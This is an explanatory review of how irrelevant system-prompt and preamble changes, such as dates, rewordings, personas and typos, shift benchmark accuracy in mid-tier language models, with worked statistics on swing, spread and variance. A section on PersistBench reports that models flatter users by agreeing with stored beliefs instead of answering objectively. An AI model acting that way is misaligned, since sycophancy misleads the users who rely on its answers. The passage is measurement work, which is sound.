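# Mid-Tier Language Models under System-Prompt Changes: Why Accuracy Shifts Differ between Models and What They Mean for Benchmark Scores

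## What does it mean for a model to be fragile under a system-prompt change?

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chat assistant is a large language model trained further on conversations (post-training). It answers a question by continuing a transcript that ends with the question. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right.

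A model is fragile under a system-prompt change to the extent that its answers to the same questions depend on wording in the system prompt that is irrelevant to those questions. A system prompt is text, usually from a developer, that often precedes the user's message in a chat and sets a role, rules or an output format. A typical one is "You are a helpful assistant." This doesn't help answer a question about organic chemistry, so a model should do equally well with or without it.

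This definition excludes changes that a developer makes to alter the reply. If a developer instructs the model to answer in riddles and accuracy falls, the model has followed its instructions. Personas and instructions to reason step by step are harder to classify because they could plausibly help or hurt accuracy, and much of the research concerns them.

### How the system prompt reaches the model

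*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) defines a prompt as any input that guides a generative model's output, and a prompt template as a function with slots for text. A chat template is a prompt template for a whole conversation. Software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. The template turns this list into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads (Hugging Face, *Chat templates*). Control tokens mark where each message begins or ends. Many templates also add a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the model writes a reply instead of continuing the user's message.

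The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as a single run of text, normally with the system prompt first. In one of Hugging Face's examples, an instruction to respond in the style of a pirate comes before the user's question. Because there is no separate channel for instructions, anything in the system prompt can shift the probability of every word that follows, including the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

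Templates differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model but mark the user's turn with different control tokens, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones would make either model drastically worse. The place of the system prompt varies too. Earlier models in Google's Gemma family recognise only a user and a model role, and Google tells developers in *Gemma formatting and system instructions* to put system-level instructions in the user's first message. Gemma 4 has a separate system turn, described in Google's Chinese-language guide *Gemma 4 提示格式*. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use a "system" message for the model's identity, the date and the level of reasoning effort, and a "developer" message for what is usually called the system prompt. A tester who gives these models the same system prompt is therefore inserting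 the same words at different points, inside different markup.

### Why every benchmark run contains a choice

A harness is the code and settings used to score a model on a benchmark. These determine the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, how the model generates text and how the software reads its answer. In the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, the tester sets the chat template and the system instruction separately. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, turning on the template also removes the space that otherwise separates question from answer, and presents any worked examples as earlier turns of a conversation. Two teams can therefore report a five-example MMLU score for the same model after giving it noticeably different text.

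Leaving the system prompt blank is still a choice, because different models then receive different text. Qwen 2.5's template inserts a default: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Qwen 3 dropped this default, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) and Qwen's documentation. The templates of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS insert the current date above whatever the developer writes. In *Dating the Model* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues found that companies that serve models over the internet also add the date. They called Qwen 3 through one such service, OpenRouter, with an empty system prompt and no internet access, and the model correctly gave the day's date. Qwen 3's template contains no date, so the provider must have added it.

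Other defaults change how a model works through a problem. In NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, the system prompt turns extended reasoning on or off with the values "detailed thinking on" and "detailed thinking off" (*Passing System Prompts for Advanced Reasoning*), so an evaluator has to choose one for each run. The default system message of QwQ, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba, once told the model to think step by step. In *Remove CoT prompt from chat template*, the user SumanthRH argued that this line conflicts with tests like MMLU, which expect a bare answer. More recently, *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, an unofficial replacement template, complains that the official Qwen 3.8 template sets reasoning effort to "xhigh" unless told otherwise. This is a third party's account of a rival product, but a default can indeed decide how long a model reasons before it answers.

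Testers have handled this in different ways. The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, at one time ran chat models exactly as it ran the others. When a user asked about this (winddude, in *How is lm-evaluation-harness run for chat and instruct models?*), the team replied that it did not yet use system prompts and called this a known limitation. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares 36 models, each with the system-prompt setting that its provider recommends. Using identical text for every model makes the inputs comparable but may test some models under conditions they were not trained for. Recommended settings avoid that problem, but the models being compared then receive different inputs.

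### What counts as mid-tier

"Mid-tier" has no agreed definition. It can mean a model with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), such as Google's Gemma 4 31B or Qwen3.8-27B. It can also mean a model in the middle of a vendor's product range, such as Anthropic's Sonnet models, which the company sells above Haiku and below Opus.

The two uses are not interchangeable. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Sonnet model falls within the first range, and a finding about 30-billion-parameter open models may not apply to it. The models that count as mid-tier also change over time. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 was the largest of its family in 2023, but a model of that size is now at the upper end of the mid-tier range.

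### Swing, spread and flips

A preamble is any passage placed before an otherwise unchanged question, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. The swing is a model's accuracy with a given preamble minus its accuracy without it, in percentage points. A flip is a question whose answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when only the prompt changes. The swing can hide flips. In an invented example, two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a tester then adds the same preamble for both.

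| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the preamble | 700 | 700 |
| Right answers lost | 20 | 90 |
| Right answers gained | 20 | 10 |
| Correct with the preamble | 700 | 620 |
| Swing | 0 points | −8 points |
| Flips | 40 | 100 |

The swing is gains minus losses, divided by the number of questions. Flips are gains plus losses. Model A scores 70% with and without the preamble, even though 40 questions changed from right to wrong or back. Losses can be much larger without changing the score. A model with 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones could lose 300 right answers, gain 300 others and still score 70%. This would matter to a developer who depends on particular answers, and to anyone who plans to reuse the result on another set of questions, where gains and losses might not cancel.

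Counting flips also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, which can happen on a question with four options. The number of changed answers is therefore at least as large as the number of flips, and often larger.

With more than two prompts, the natural measure is the spread, which is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. If Model B scored 71% under a third prompt, its spread would be 9 points. Adding prompts to a set can widen the spread but never narrow it, so spreads over five prompts and over a hundred are not directly comparable.

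Researchers first noticed this sensitivity in user prompts. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) lists work from 2021 and 2022 on how predictions vary with the format of a prompt and the order of its worked examples. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) gave the spread its present definition in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only formatting, such as separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options, and found a median spread of 7.5 points across 53 tasks, with ten formats per task. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested even smaller changes on eleven classification tasks in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*. Adding one space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 predictions (the model was then GPT-3.5), while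 its accuracy went from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%. Not all of those changes were flips, but in the eight tasks with only two valid labels, any move from one label to the other is a flip. Opening with "Howdy!" lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for ChatGPT and 3.1 for LLaMA-2-13B. All of these models have since been superseded, but the effect persists in models from 2025 and 2026.

### Why some shifts reorder models and others do not

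A preamble that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount would be a nuisance, but a ranking would survive it. The trouble comes from the part of the effect that differs between models. Statisticians separate the two by writing the accuracy of model *m* under prompt *p* as a sum:

accuracy(*m*, *p*) = overall mean + model effect(*m*) + prompt effect(*p*) + interaction(*m*, *p*)

The model effect is how far a model's average over all the prompts lies above or below the overall mean. The prompt effect is the same for a prompt, averaged over all the models. The interaction is whatever remains in each cell after these have been added up. The two invented models fill a two-by-two table, here in per cent:

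| | No preamble | Preamble | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Model B | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Average | 70 | 66 | −4 |

The overall mean is 68. Model A averages 70, so its model effect is +2, and Model B averages 66, so its effect is −2. The prompt effect is +2 without the preamble and −2 with it. Adding these effects to the mean gives predicted scores of 72 without the preamble and 68 with it for Model A, and 68 and 64 for Model B. Each prediction is off by 2 points, and this difference is the interaction. The preamble lowers scores by 4 points on average, but it leaves Model A's score unchanged and lowers Model B's by 8 points.

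Subtracting Model B's accuracy from Model A's under a single prompt cancels the overall mean and the prompt effect, because both models share them. This leaves the difference in model effects, which is the same under every prompt, plus the difference in interactions, which can vary. Only the interaction can therefore change which model is ahead. For example, if Model B had started at 73% and had the same swing of −8, it would lead by 3 points without the preamble and trail by 5 with it.

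The hidden dates are a real case in which nearly all of the effect is interaction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran nine models on three multiple-choice benchmarks with each day of 2024 in the system prompt, and checked for every pair of models whether the dates that helped one also helped the other. The 108 correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.25, centred on zero, and a date moved both models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would give. If some dates were simply better than others, the correlations would have been clearly positive. Dates are an extreme case because they give the model no instruction. A system prompt with real content probably has some shared effect as well, but the interaction can still be large. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, one persona prompt made Qwen3-8B significantly less reliable at following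 instructions and had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B.

An interaction measured in percentage points depends partly on where each model starts. If a preamble cuts the odds of a right answer by a third for every model, a model at 50% falls to 40%, while one at 90% falls only to about 86%. The first looks more than twice as fragile, even though the odds fell by the same proportion for both. The invented models avoid this problem because they start at the same accuracy, 70%. A mid-tier model and a frontier model usually start at different accuracies on the same benchmark, and this alone may explain some of the difference between their swings.

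## How far does accuracy move when only the system prompt changes?

Changes that add no new instruction, such as a different date or a paraphrase, typically move multiple-choice accuracy by about half a percentage point, though the best and worst of several versions can differ by a few points. Scores on written maths and code vary more, but some of that variation probably comes from chance in how the model writes its answer. Personas can lower accuracy much more. In one comparison of five models, three lost between 1 and 3 points on MMLU and the other two lost about 20.

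### Changing nothing but the date

The hidden-date experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues isolates the effect of the system prompt unusually well, because in most tests the prompt was a single line giving one of the 366 dates of 2024. GPT-OSS-120B screened the questions and found none whose answer depended on the date. The experiment tested nine models with between 4 and 120 billion parameters.

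Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science). For these, the software chose the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability. The models also had to solve school maths problems (GSM8K), write Python functions (HumanEval) and translate English into German, Finnish and Czech. The table gives the gap between each model's scores with its worst and best dates, in percentage points.

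| Benchmark | Average gap, nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.30 | 3.51 |
| GPQA | 3.80 | 6.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.46 | 2.53 |
| GSM8K | 7.75 | 14.42 |
| HumanEval | 4.81 | 7.32 |

The gap averaged 2.52 points across the three multiple-choice tests and reached 2.84 BLEU points in translation. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

Most of the change in accuracy came from questions the model was already unsure about. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 84% when its answer was the same on every date, and 42% when the answer changed. ARC-Challenge is the easiest of the three multiple-choice tests for these models and also has the smallest gaps.

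Including a date did not systematically raise or lower accuracy. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left the date out, every model's multiple-choice score was within the range of its scores with dates. A date that suited a model on one benchmark did not tend to suit it on another, with the 27 correlations ranging from −0.16 to 0.15. Putting five worked examples in the prompt narrowed the average gap only slightly, from 2.52 points to 2.27.

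The researchers also tested a commercial model, GPT-5.1, on the three multiple-choice benchmarks from 3 to 9 December 2025. They left the system prompt empty because OpenAI's servers add the date. Accuracy varied most on GPQA, by 4 points. They ran every test twice for each date and got the same score both times, so random variation within a day is an unlikely explanation. However, OpenAI might also have changed its software or hardware during the week, and an outsider could not tell. The tests on open models don't have this problem, because the researchers controlled the whole set-up.

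### The gap between extremes is not the usual shift

The gap between the best and worst of 366 dates is much larger than the typical difference between two dates. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 366 lie about six standard deviations apart. The 6.06-point gap on GPQA therefore implies a standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the mean) of about 1 point. Dividing the other gaps by six gives about 0.4 points for the average gap on the multiple-choice tests, 0.8 for HumanEval and 1.3 for GSM8K.

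We can check this estimate directly in one case, Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.78%. The model scores about 67%, so its standard deviation is about 0.5 points. Its gap of 2.11 points is therefore about four standard deviations wide, and dividing it by six gives a somewhat low figure. A likely reason is that the model's answers change on only a handful of questions, which limits how far the score can move. Even so, the typical shift is only half a point.

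The size of the question sets matters too, and the sets may have been smaller than listed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list 14,042 questions for MMLU and 1,319 for GSM8K, and mention no subsets. Yet seven of the nine MMLU gaps are, to two decimals, whole multiples of 1/285. For example, gaps of 1.40, 1.75, 2.11, 2.46 and 3.51 points correspond to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10 questions out of 285. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are likewise multiples of 1/132. The three exceptions across both benchmarks miss by only 0.02 or 0.03 points. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the gaps could have taken many more values with the full sets. Both numbers are also plausible sample sizes, since 285 is five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and 132 is a tenth of GSM8K.

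If this inference is right, Llama 3.1 8B answered six more questions correctly with the best date of the year than with the worst. The gap would probably be smaller on the full benchmark. If a date affects each question independently, the standard deviation of the score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The full MMLU is about 49 times as large as a 285-question sample, so the average gap would fall by a factor of seven, from 2.30 points to about 0.3. For GSM8K, the average would fall from 7.75 points to about 2.5. The near-zero correlations between benchmarks support the assumption of independence, since a date that generally made a model better or worse would have produced positive correlations.

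However, the accuracy of at least some models drifted over the year on some benchmarks, perhaps because neighbouring dates share most of their text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues correlated accuracy with the date's position in the year for each model and benchmark. The median correlation was 0.02, but individual values ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, so the direction of the drift varied by model and benchmark. With 366 independent dates, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond 0.1 in either direction.

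### Rewording the system prompt

Developers are more likely to reword a system prompt than to change the date in it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried six versions of the system prompt with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. One was empty, one was "You are a helpful assistant", and the others asked for accuracy or described the model as good at multiple-choice questions. The coefficient of variation was 0.78%, the same as for the dates, or a standard deviation of about half a point. Six draws from a normal distribution span about 2.5 standard deviations, so a tester trying six such wordings could expect the highest and lowest scores to differ by about 1.3 points. Changing the user's location in the system prompt had an effect of similar size.

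Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the same measurement for technical settings unrelated to the prompt. The coefficient was 0.61% for batch size (the number of questions processed together), 0.52% for numerical precision and 0.48% for the type of graphics processor. Shuffling the answer options gave 0.75%. They conclude that the date matters more than the technical settings, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The standard deviations for date and batch size differ by only 0.11 points of accuracy, less than one question in 285, and the figures for precision and processor each come from only three settings. A safer conclusion is that a harmless change to the system prompt shifts this model's score about as much as a change of hardware or option order.

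Rewording a longer and more demanding system prompt also changed accuracy only modestly. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies whether models benefit from changing their approach partway through a problem. Its system prompt for maths tells the model to identify the goal and the constraints, choose a method, check the result and put the final answer between tags. The study tested five paraphrases of this prompt on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, using Qwen2.5-1.5B at four stages of reinforcement learning. This model is well below the mid-tier range. It always chose its most probable next word, so random sampling did not affect the results.

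| Training stage | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest and highest (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.8 | 0.8 | 30.8, 33.2 | 2.4 |
| After 500 steps | 38.8 | 1.2 | 36.6, 40.0 | 3.4 |
| After 1,000 steps | 38.3 | 1.0 | 36.8, 39.8 | 3.0 |
| Final | 40.2 | 0.7 | 39.5, 41.4 | 1.9 |

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call these changes modest and report that their conclusions stay the same. That is reasonable for the total gain from training, which is 8.4 points. It would not be for the small fall between 500 and 1,000 steps, since half a point is less than the standard deviation among paraphrases. A spread of 2 to 3 points can be negligible or decisive, depending on the difference that a researcher wants to detect.

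### Written answers add a second source of variation

A model usually picks each word of its answer at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next with the same prompt. The measured difference in accuracy between two system prompts therefore includes this random variation as well as any effect of the prompts.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate the two. They study prompt optimisation, the automatic search for a system prompt that raises a model's accuracy. Suppose that a tester tries *N* system prompts on one question and collects *M* responses under each. Let *pₙ* be the true probability of a correct response under prompt *n*, and *p̄* the average of these probabilities. The expected variance of the measured accuracies is then

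(*N* − 1)/*N*² × Σ *pₙ*(1 − *pₙ*)/*M* + 1/*N* × Σ (*pₙ* − *p̄*)²

The first term is the variance among responses. It comes from sampling and shrinks as *M* grows. The second term is the variance among system prompts, which reflects real differences and does not depend on *M*.

Suppose, for example, that eight system prompts give a model a 40% chance of solving a problem and eight others give it a 60% chance. The variance in the chance of success across prompts is 0.01. With one response per prompt, random sampling adds an average of 0.225 to the variance in measured accuracy, so real differences between prompts make up only 4% of the total. With 128 responses per prompt, sampling adds about 0.0018, and the real differences make up 85%.

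The way answers were sampled matters for interpreting the large gaps for GSM8K. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sampled the models' written answers at each model's default settings and fixed the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices. Repeating a run with the same date then gave exactly the same text, and they conclude that all the remaining variation comes from the date. But fixing the seed doesn't make a run representative. A new date slightly changes the probabilities, so the same random numbers can select a different word, after which the rest of the solution may differ. This is much like drawing a new sample, so a model's score might change from day to day even if its chance of solving each problem were the same on every date.

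Sampling could account for much of the variation. On 132 questions, a standard deviation of 1.3 points is less than two questions. A dozen problems that a model solves half the time would produce this even if the date had no effect. The largest gap, 14.42 points for GPT-OSS-120B, would need about 40 such problems, so sampling is a less convincing explanation there. Running each date with several seeds would show how much of the variation comes from sampling.

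The same doubt affects a finding about chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues expected this to make Llama 3.1 8B steadier on MMLU, but its accuracy varied more from date to date. They explain that the date alters the first words of the reasoning and that the differences then build up. This is plausible, and it matters because current models often reason at length before answering. But adding chain of thought also introduced sampling, since the model sampled every word, whereas without it the software read the answer from the probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that scores vary more when the model reasons in writing, but not how much of the increase comes from the date.

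### Some tasks separate system prompts and others hardly do

Gao and colleagues applied their formula to IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise constraints on its output, and AIME, a mathematics competition. They had Qwen3-4B, a small model, write 16 system prompts, then collected 128 responses from the same model for every combination of system prompt and question, using 64 training questions for IFBench and the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The variance among system prompts was much larger than the variance among responses on IFBench, but smaller on AIME.

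The difference arises partly because IFBench questions resemble one another more than AIME problems do. They all test obeying constraints, so a system prompt that helps with one tends to help with others. AIME problems need different methods, and a prompt that helps with one can hurt on another. When Gao and colleagues averaged over more AIME problems, these effects cancelled out and the system prompts became harder to tell apart. The ratio of prompt variance to response variance fell on AIME, even with the number of responses per question held constant, but stayed level on IFBench.

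A small spread on a whole benchmark can therefore hide larger effects on individual questions, just as a swing of zero can hide many flips. When Gao and colleagues tried to improve the system prompt by reinforcement learning, training on all 30 AIME questions did not help. Training on one question at a time raised accuracy on that question, with larger gains on questions where the original 16 prompts had differed more.

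Some system prompts may still help with mathematics, despite the AIME result. Gao and colleagues then trained on just two AIME questions, chosen because accuracy on them differed clearly between system prompts. The resulting prompt improved accuracy on other reasoning benchmarks and also helped a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The 16 original prompts were a narrow sample of what a developer might write, because one model wrote them all from one set of instructions.

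The wording of the system prompt also seems to matter little in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests what happens when an assistant stores facts about a user and inserts them into the system prompt of later conversations. A model fails if it brings a stored fact into an unrelated topic (leakage), or if it agrees with a stored belief when it should give an objective answer (sycophancy). The median failure rate over 18 models was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues report that these failures are consistent across different system prompts.

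These are failure rates as graded by another language model, not accuracies, and the sycophancy rates are too close to 100% to show much about sensitivity to the system prompt. The scoring rule raises the rates, since a model fails a test case if any one of three responses fails. If responses fail independently, a model whose responses fail 70% of the time would fail 97.3% of test cases, and one whose responses fail 90% of the time would fail 99.9%. A system prompt could therefore make individual responses much better or worse with hardly any effect on the reported rate. The leakage result is more informative because the models' rates ranged from 4% to 91%, so they could rise or fall measurably.

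Even in this study, failure rates depended on the system prompt's instructions and the facts it contained, though the failures persisted under different wordings. Pulipaka and colleagues tested five models with an instruction to use memories in every reply and with one to ignore them unless strictly necessary. The restrictive instruction reduced both kinds of failure, but the models also made less use of memories that would have helped. Replacing a user's memories with those from other test cases cut leakage by a factor of 2 to 12.

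### Personas cost accuracy on knowledge tests

A persona gives the model a role and often a description of how it should work. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested twelve personas, including a mathematician, a humanities scholar, a safety monitor and a helpful assistant. Each came in three lengths, from a label of about 5 tokens ("You are a mathematician.") to a description of about 150. The main comparison covers five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at the lower end of the mid-tier range.

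On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. These drops of 3.6 and 5.3 points are better established than the effects of dates. Hu and colleagues used all 14,042 questions, which puts the standard error below half a point, and they read the answers from the probabilities of the four letters, so random sampling did not affect the results. The longer descriptions lowered accuracy more, but they also contained more instructions. Testing neutral text of the same length would have shown whether length or content was responsible.

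The loss varied by subject. Hu and colleagues matched each group of subjects with a suitable persona. With these personas, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in science and the humanities was the same, to one decimal, as without a persona. It fell by 4.6 points in the social sciences and by 5.7 in the remaining subjects, for which they used the helpful assistant persona. The first two results do not fully support their statement that expert personas underperform in all four groups. Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 4.8 points across all twelve personas, whether or not they suited the subject.

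Across the five models, the loss with matched personas ranged from 1.4 points for Mistral 7B to 22.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, two models of almost the same size. The Llama result needs caution because an error in the test may have caused it. Llama's accuracy in the social sciences dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. A model that had forgotten the material would still score about 25%, so something probably disturbed its choice of letter. The same persona lowered its accuracy by only 6.2 points in the remaining subjects, and it is hard to see why a description of a helpful assistant would ruin answers about economics and leave most others intact.

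Removing the default system prompt also lowered accuracy. When Hu and colleagues replaced the default with an empty message in models that had one, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.4 points on MMLU and Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.4. Llama's drop is larger than the shifts Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on the same model with different wordings and dates, although the two teams built their prompts differently.

Personas did help with some other tasks. A long description of a safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests refused on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals out of 79 prompts. Results were mixed on MT-Bench, where another language model grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10. With matched personas, Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.60 in science and 0.40 in reasoning but lost 0.65 in coding. Each category contains only ten questions, and the margins of error are often about as large as these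 changes. Hu and colleagues conclude that personas consistently help with tasks that depend on style, format and safety. But Mistral 7B's scores fell in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and roleplay, and its average dropped from 8.74 to 7.16.

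## How differently do models of similar size respond to the same change?

The same persona can lower one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15 points and leave another's unchanged, while typos lower both by about 9 points. Which of two similar-sized models looks more fragile depends on the kind of change, and often on the benchmark. The evidence here comes from three studies that changed the user's message rather than the system prompt, although one does not specify exactly where it placed the personas.

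### The same persona on different models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The benchmarks were MMLU, GPQA, ARC, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). The four kinds of change were word-level errors such as typos, paraphrasing, "prompt augmentation", and padding each end of the text with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks.

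Prompt augmentation is the closest of these to an added preamble. It has three versions: a persona, an emotional phrase, and a paraphrase that adds explanation. Romanou and colleagues used one fixed system prompt, in which they let the model reason freely and told it to put its answer letter between tags. They do not state where they put the persona, but it was probably in the user's message because the system prompt was fixed.

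Of the three augmentations, the persona hurt Llama 3.1 8B most, lowering its average over the six benchmarks by 14.78 points. Qwen3-8B lost only 0.95 points under its worst augmentation, the explanatory paraphrase, and the persona changed its average by just 0.05 points. The table gives the swings for these two models and for two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, all without worked examples in the prompt.

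| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the change (%) | 43.48 | 78.50 | 64.67 | 66.41 |
| Persona | −14.78 | −0.05 | −5.31 | −1.04 |
| Emotional phrase | −2.53 | −0.01 | −2.11 | −1.37 |
| Explanatory paraphrase | +1.81 | −0.95 | +2.14 | −1.88 |
| Quotation marks | −21.61 | −16.47 | −10.51 | −6.65 |
| Typos | −9.32 | −8.50 | −7.08 | −7.49 |

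The two 8-billion-parameter models start 35 points apart in accuracy, but that gap does not explain why they respond so differently to the persona. The persona roughly halved Llama's odds of a right answer. The same proportional cut in odds would have lowered Qwen's accuracy from 78.5% to about 66%, a loss of 13 points, but Qwen lost almost nothing.

Part of Llama's loss may come from answers in the wrong form. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the persona lowered its accuracy from 33.1% to 16.2%, below what random guessing would give on most of these tests. Even so, personas seem to affect this model more than most, since it also lost the most of the five models that Hu and colleagues tested with personas.

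The gap between the two models is much too large to be sampling error. The choice of questions gives each average swing a standard error of about 1 point at most, assuming the six question sets are their usual sizes. Romanou and colleagues also resampled the six benchmarks 10,000 times to see how much the averages depend on the choice of tests. For the worst augmentation, the 95% intervals run from 9.05 to 20.29 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.15 to 2.54 for Qwen3-8B.

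The evidence of a difference is weaker for the two 70-billion-parameter models, which come from the same company. Llama 3.1 70B lost 5.31 points with its worst augmentation and Llama 3.3 70B lost 1.88, but the intervals overlap (1.83 to 10.16 and 0.88 to 4.05). On MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA alone, the losses were nearly equal, at 2.94 and 2.68. Overlapping intervals do not show that the models respond alike, though, and the gap was much larger when the prompt included worked examples. The persona then lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 14.74 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 0.48.

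Romanou and colleagues ran three more models on those three benchmarks. Mistral 8B lost 4.79 points, close to Llama 3.1 8B's 5.20 and well above Qwen3-8B's 0.96. Among models with about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B lost 1.39 points, Phi-4-mini lost 0.32 and Gemma 3 4B gained 0.71. The differences among these smaller models are within sampling error, but the gap of about 4 points between Qwen3-8B and the other two 8-billion-parameter models is probably too large to be explained by it. Llama 3.1 8B's loss on these three benchmarks is only about a third of its average over all six, which implies much larger losses on ARC, MathQA and LogiQA.

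### Typos hurt all the models about equally

Romanou and colleagues found that the effect of typos on their six open-weight models (the four above plus Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B) was almost entirely shared, while the effect of the persona was mostly interaction, the part peculiar to one model. Typos lowered scores by 8.20 points on average, and each model's loss was within 1.2 points of that. The persona lowered scores by only 3.72 points on average, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 11 points more than this and Qwen3-8B almost 4 points less.

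A model that is barely affected by one irrelevant addition may still lose accuracy with another. Qwen3-8B was the least affected of the six by the persona but the second most affected by quotation marks, which lowered its accuracy by 16.47 points. Padding with spaces left its accuracy unchanged and line breaks reduced it by only 1.57 points, so the quotation marks account for its poor result on padding. They lowered accuracy by 7.17 points for Qwen3-4B and 4.64 for Qwen3-32B, so models from one family can also differ a great deal. The intervals for the 8B and 4B models' losses barely overlap (10.42 to 24.38 and 4.54 to 10.82).

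Romanou and colleagues found that augmentation shifted the accuracy of two mid-tier models in opposite directions on GSM8K, which they tested with written answers. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65.05% to 53.72%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 53.75% to 65.58%. Both changes are several times the standard error for a test of 1,319 questions. However, both starting scores are low for models of this size, which suggests that answer format caused some of the errors.

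### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

Romanou and colleagues use a variance decomposition to measure how much individual answers depend on the prompt. This splits the variation in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts.

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *pᵢ* be the share of prompts under which the model answers question *i* correctly, and *p̄* the average of these shares over all *N* questions. Then

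*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = 1/*N* × Σ (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² + 1/*N* × Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

The left side is the total variance of the ones and zeros. The first term on the right, item difficulty, is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second, prompt brittleness, is large when the model gets the same question right under some prompts and wrong under others. Here is an invented model with four questions and four prompts.

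| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | *pᵢ* | (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² | *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and each term contributes half. Romanou and colleagues define the brittleness score as the prompt term's share of the total, which is 50% for this model. Yet its accuracy is 50% under every prompt, with zero spread, because questions 2 and 3 flip in opposite directions and cancel out.

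For most of the open-weight models, prompts account for roughly half of the variance. For the two commercial models in the study, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the share is lower but above a quarter. When the share is calculated separately for each benchmark, it exceeds one half on MMLU and GPQA.

These shares are hard to compare between models with different accuracies. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions right under half of the prompts and answer the rest consistently. The prompt term is 0.025 for both. A model that averages 50% has a total variance of 0.25 and a brittleness score of 10%, while one that averages 90% has a total variance of 0.09 and a score of 28%, even though just as many of its answers depend on the prompt.

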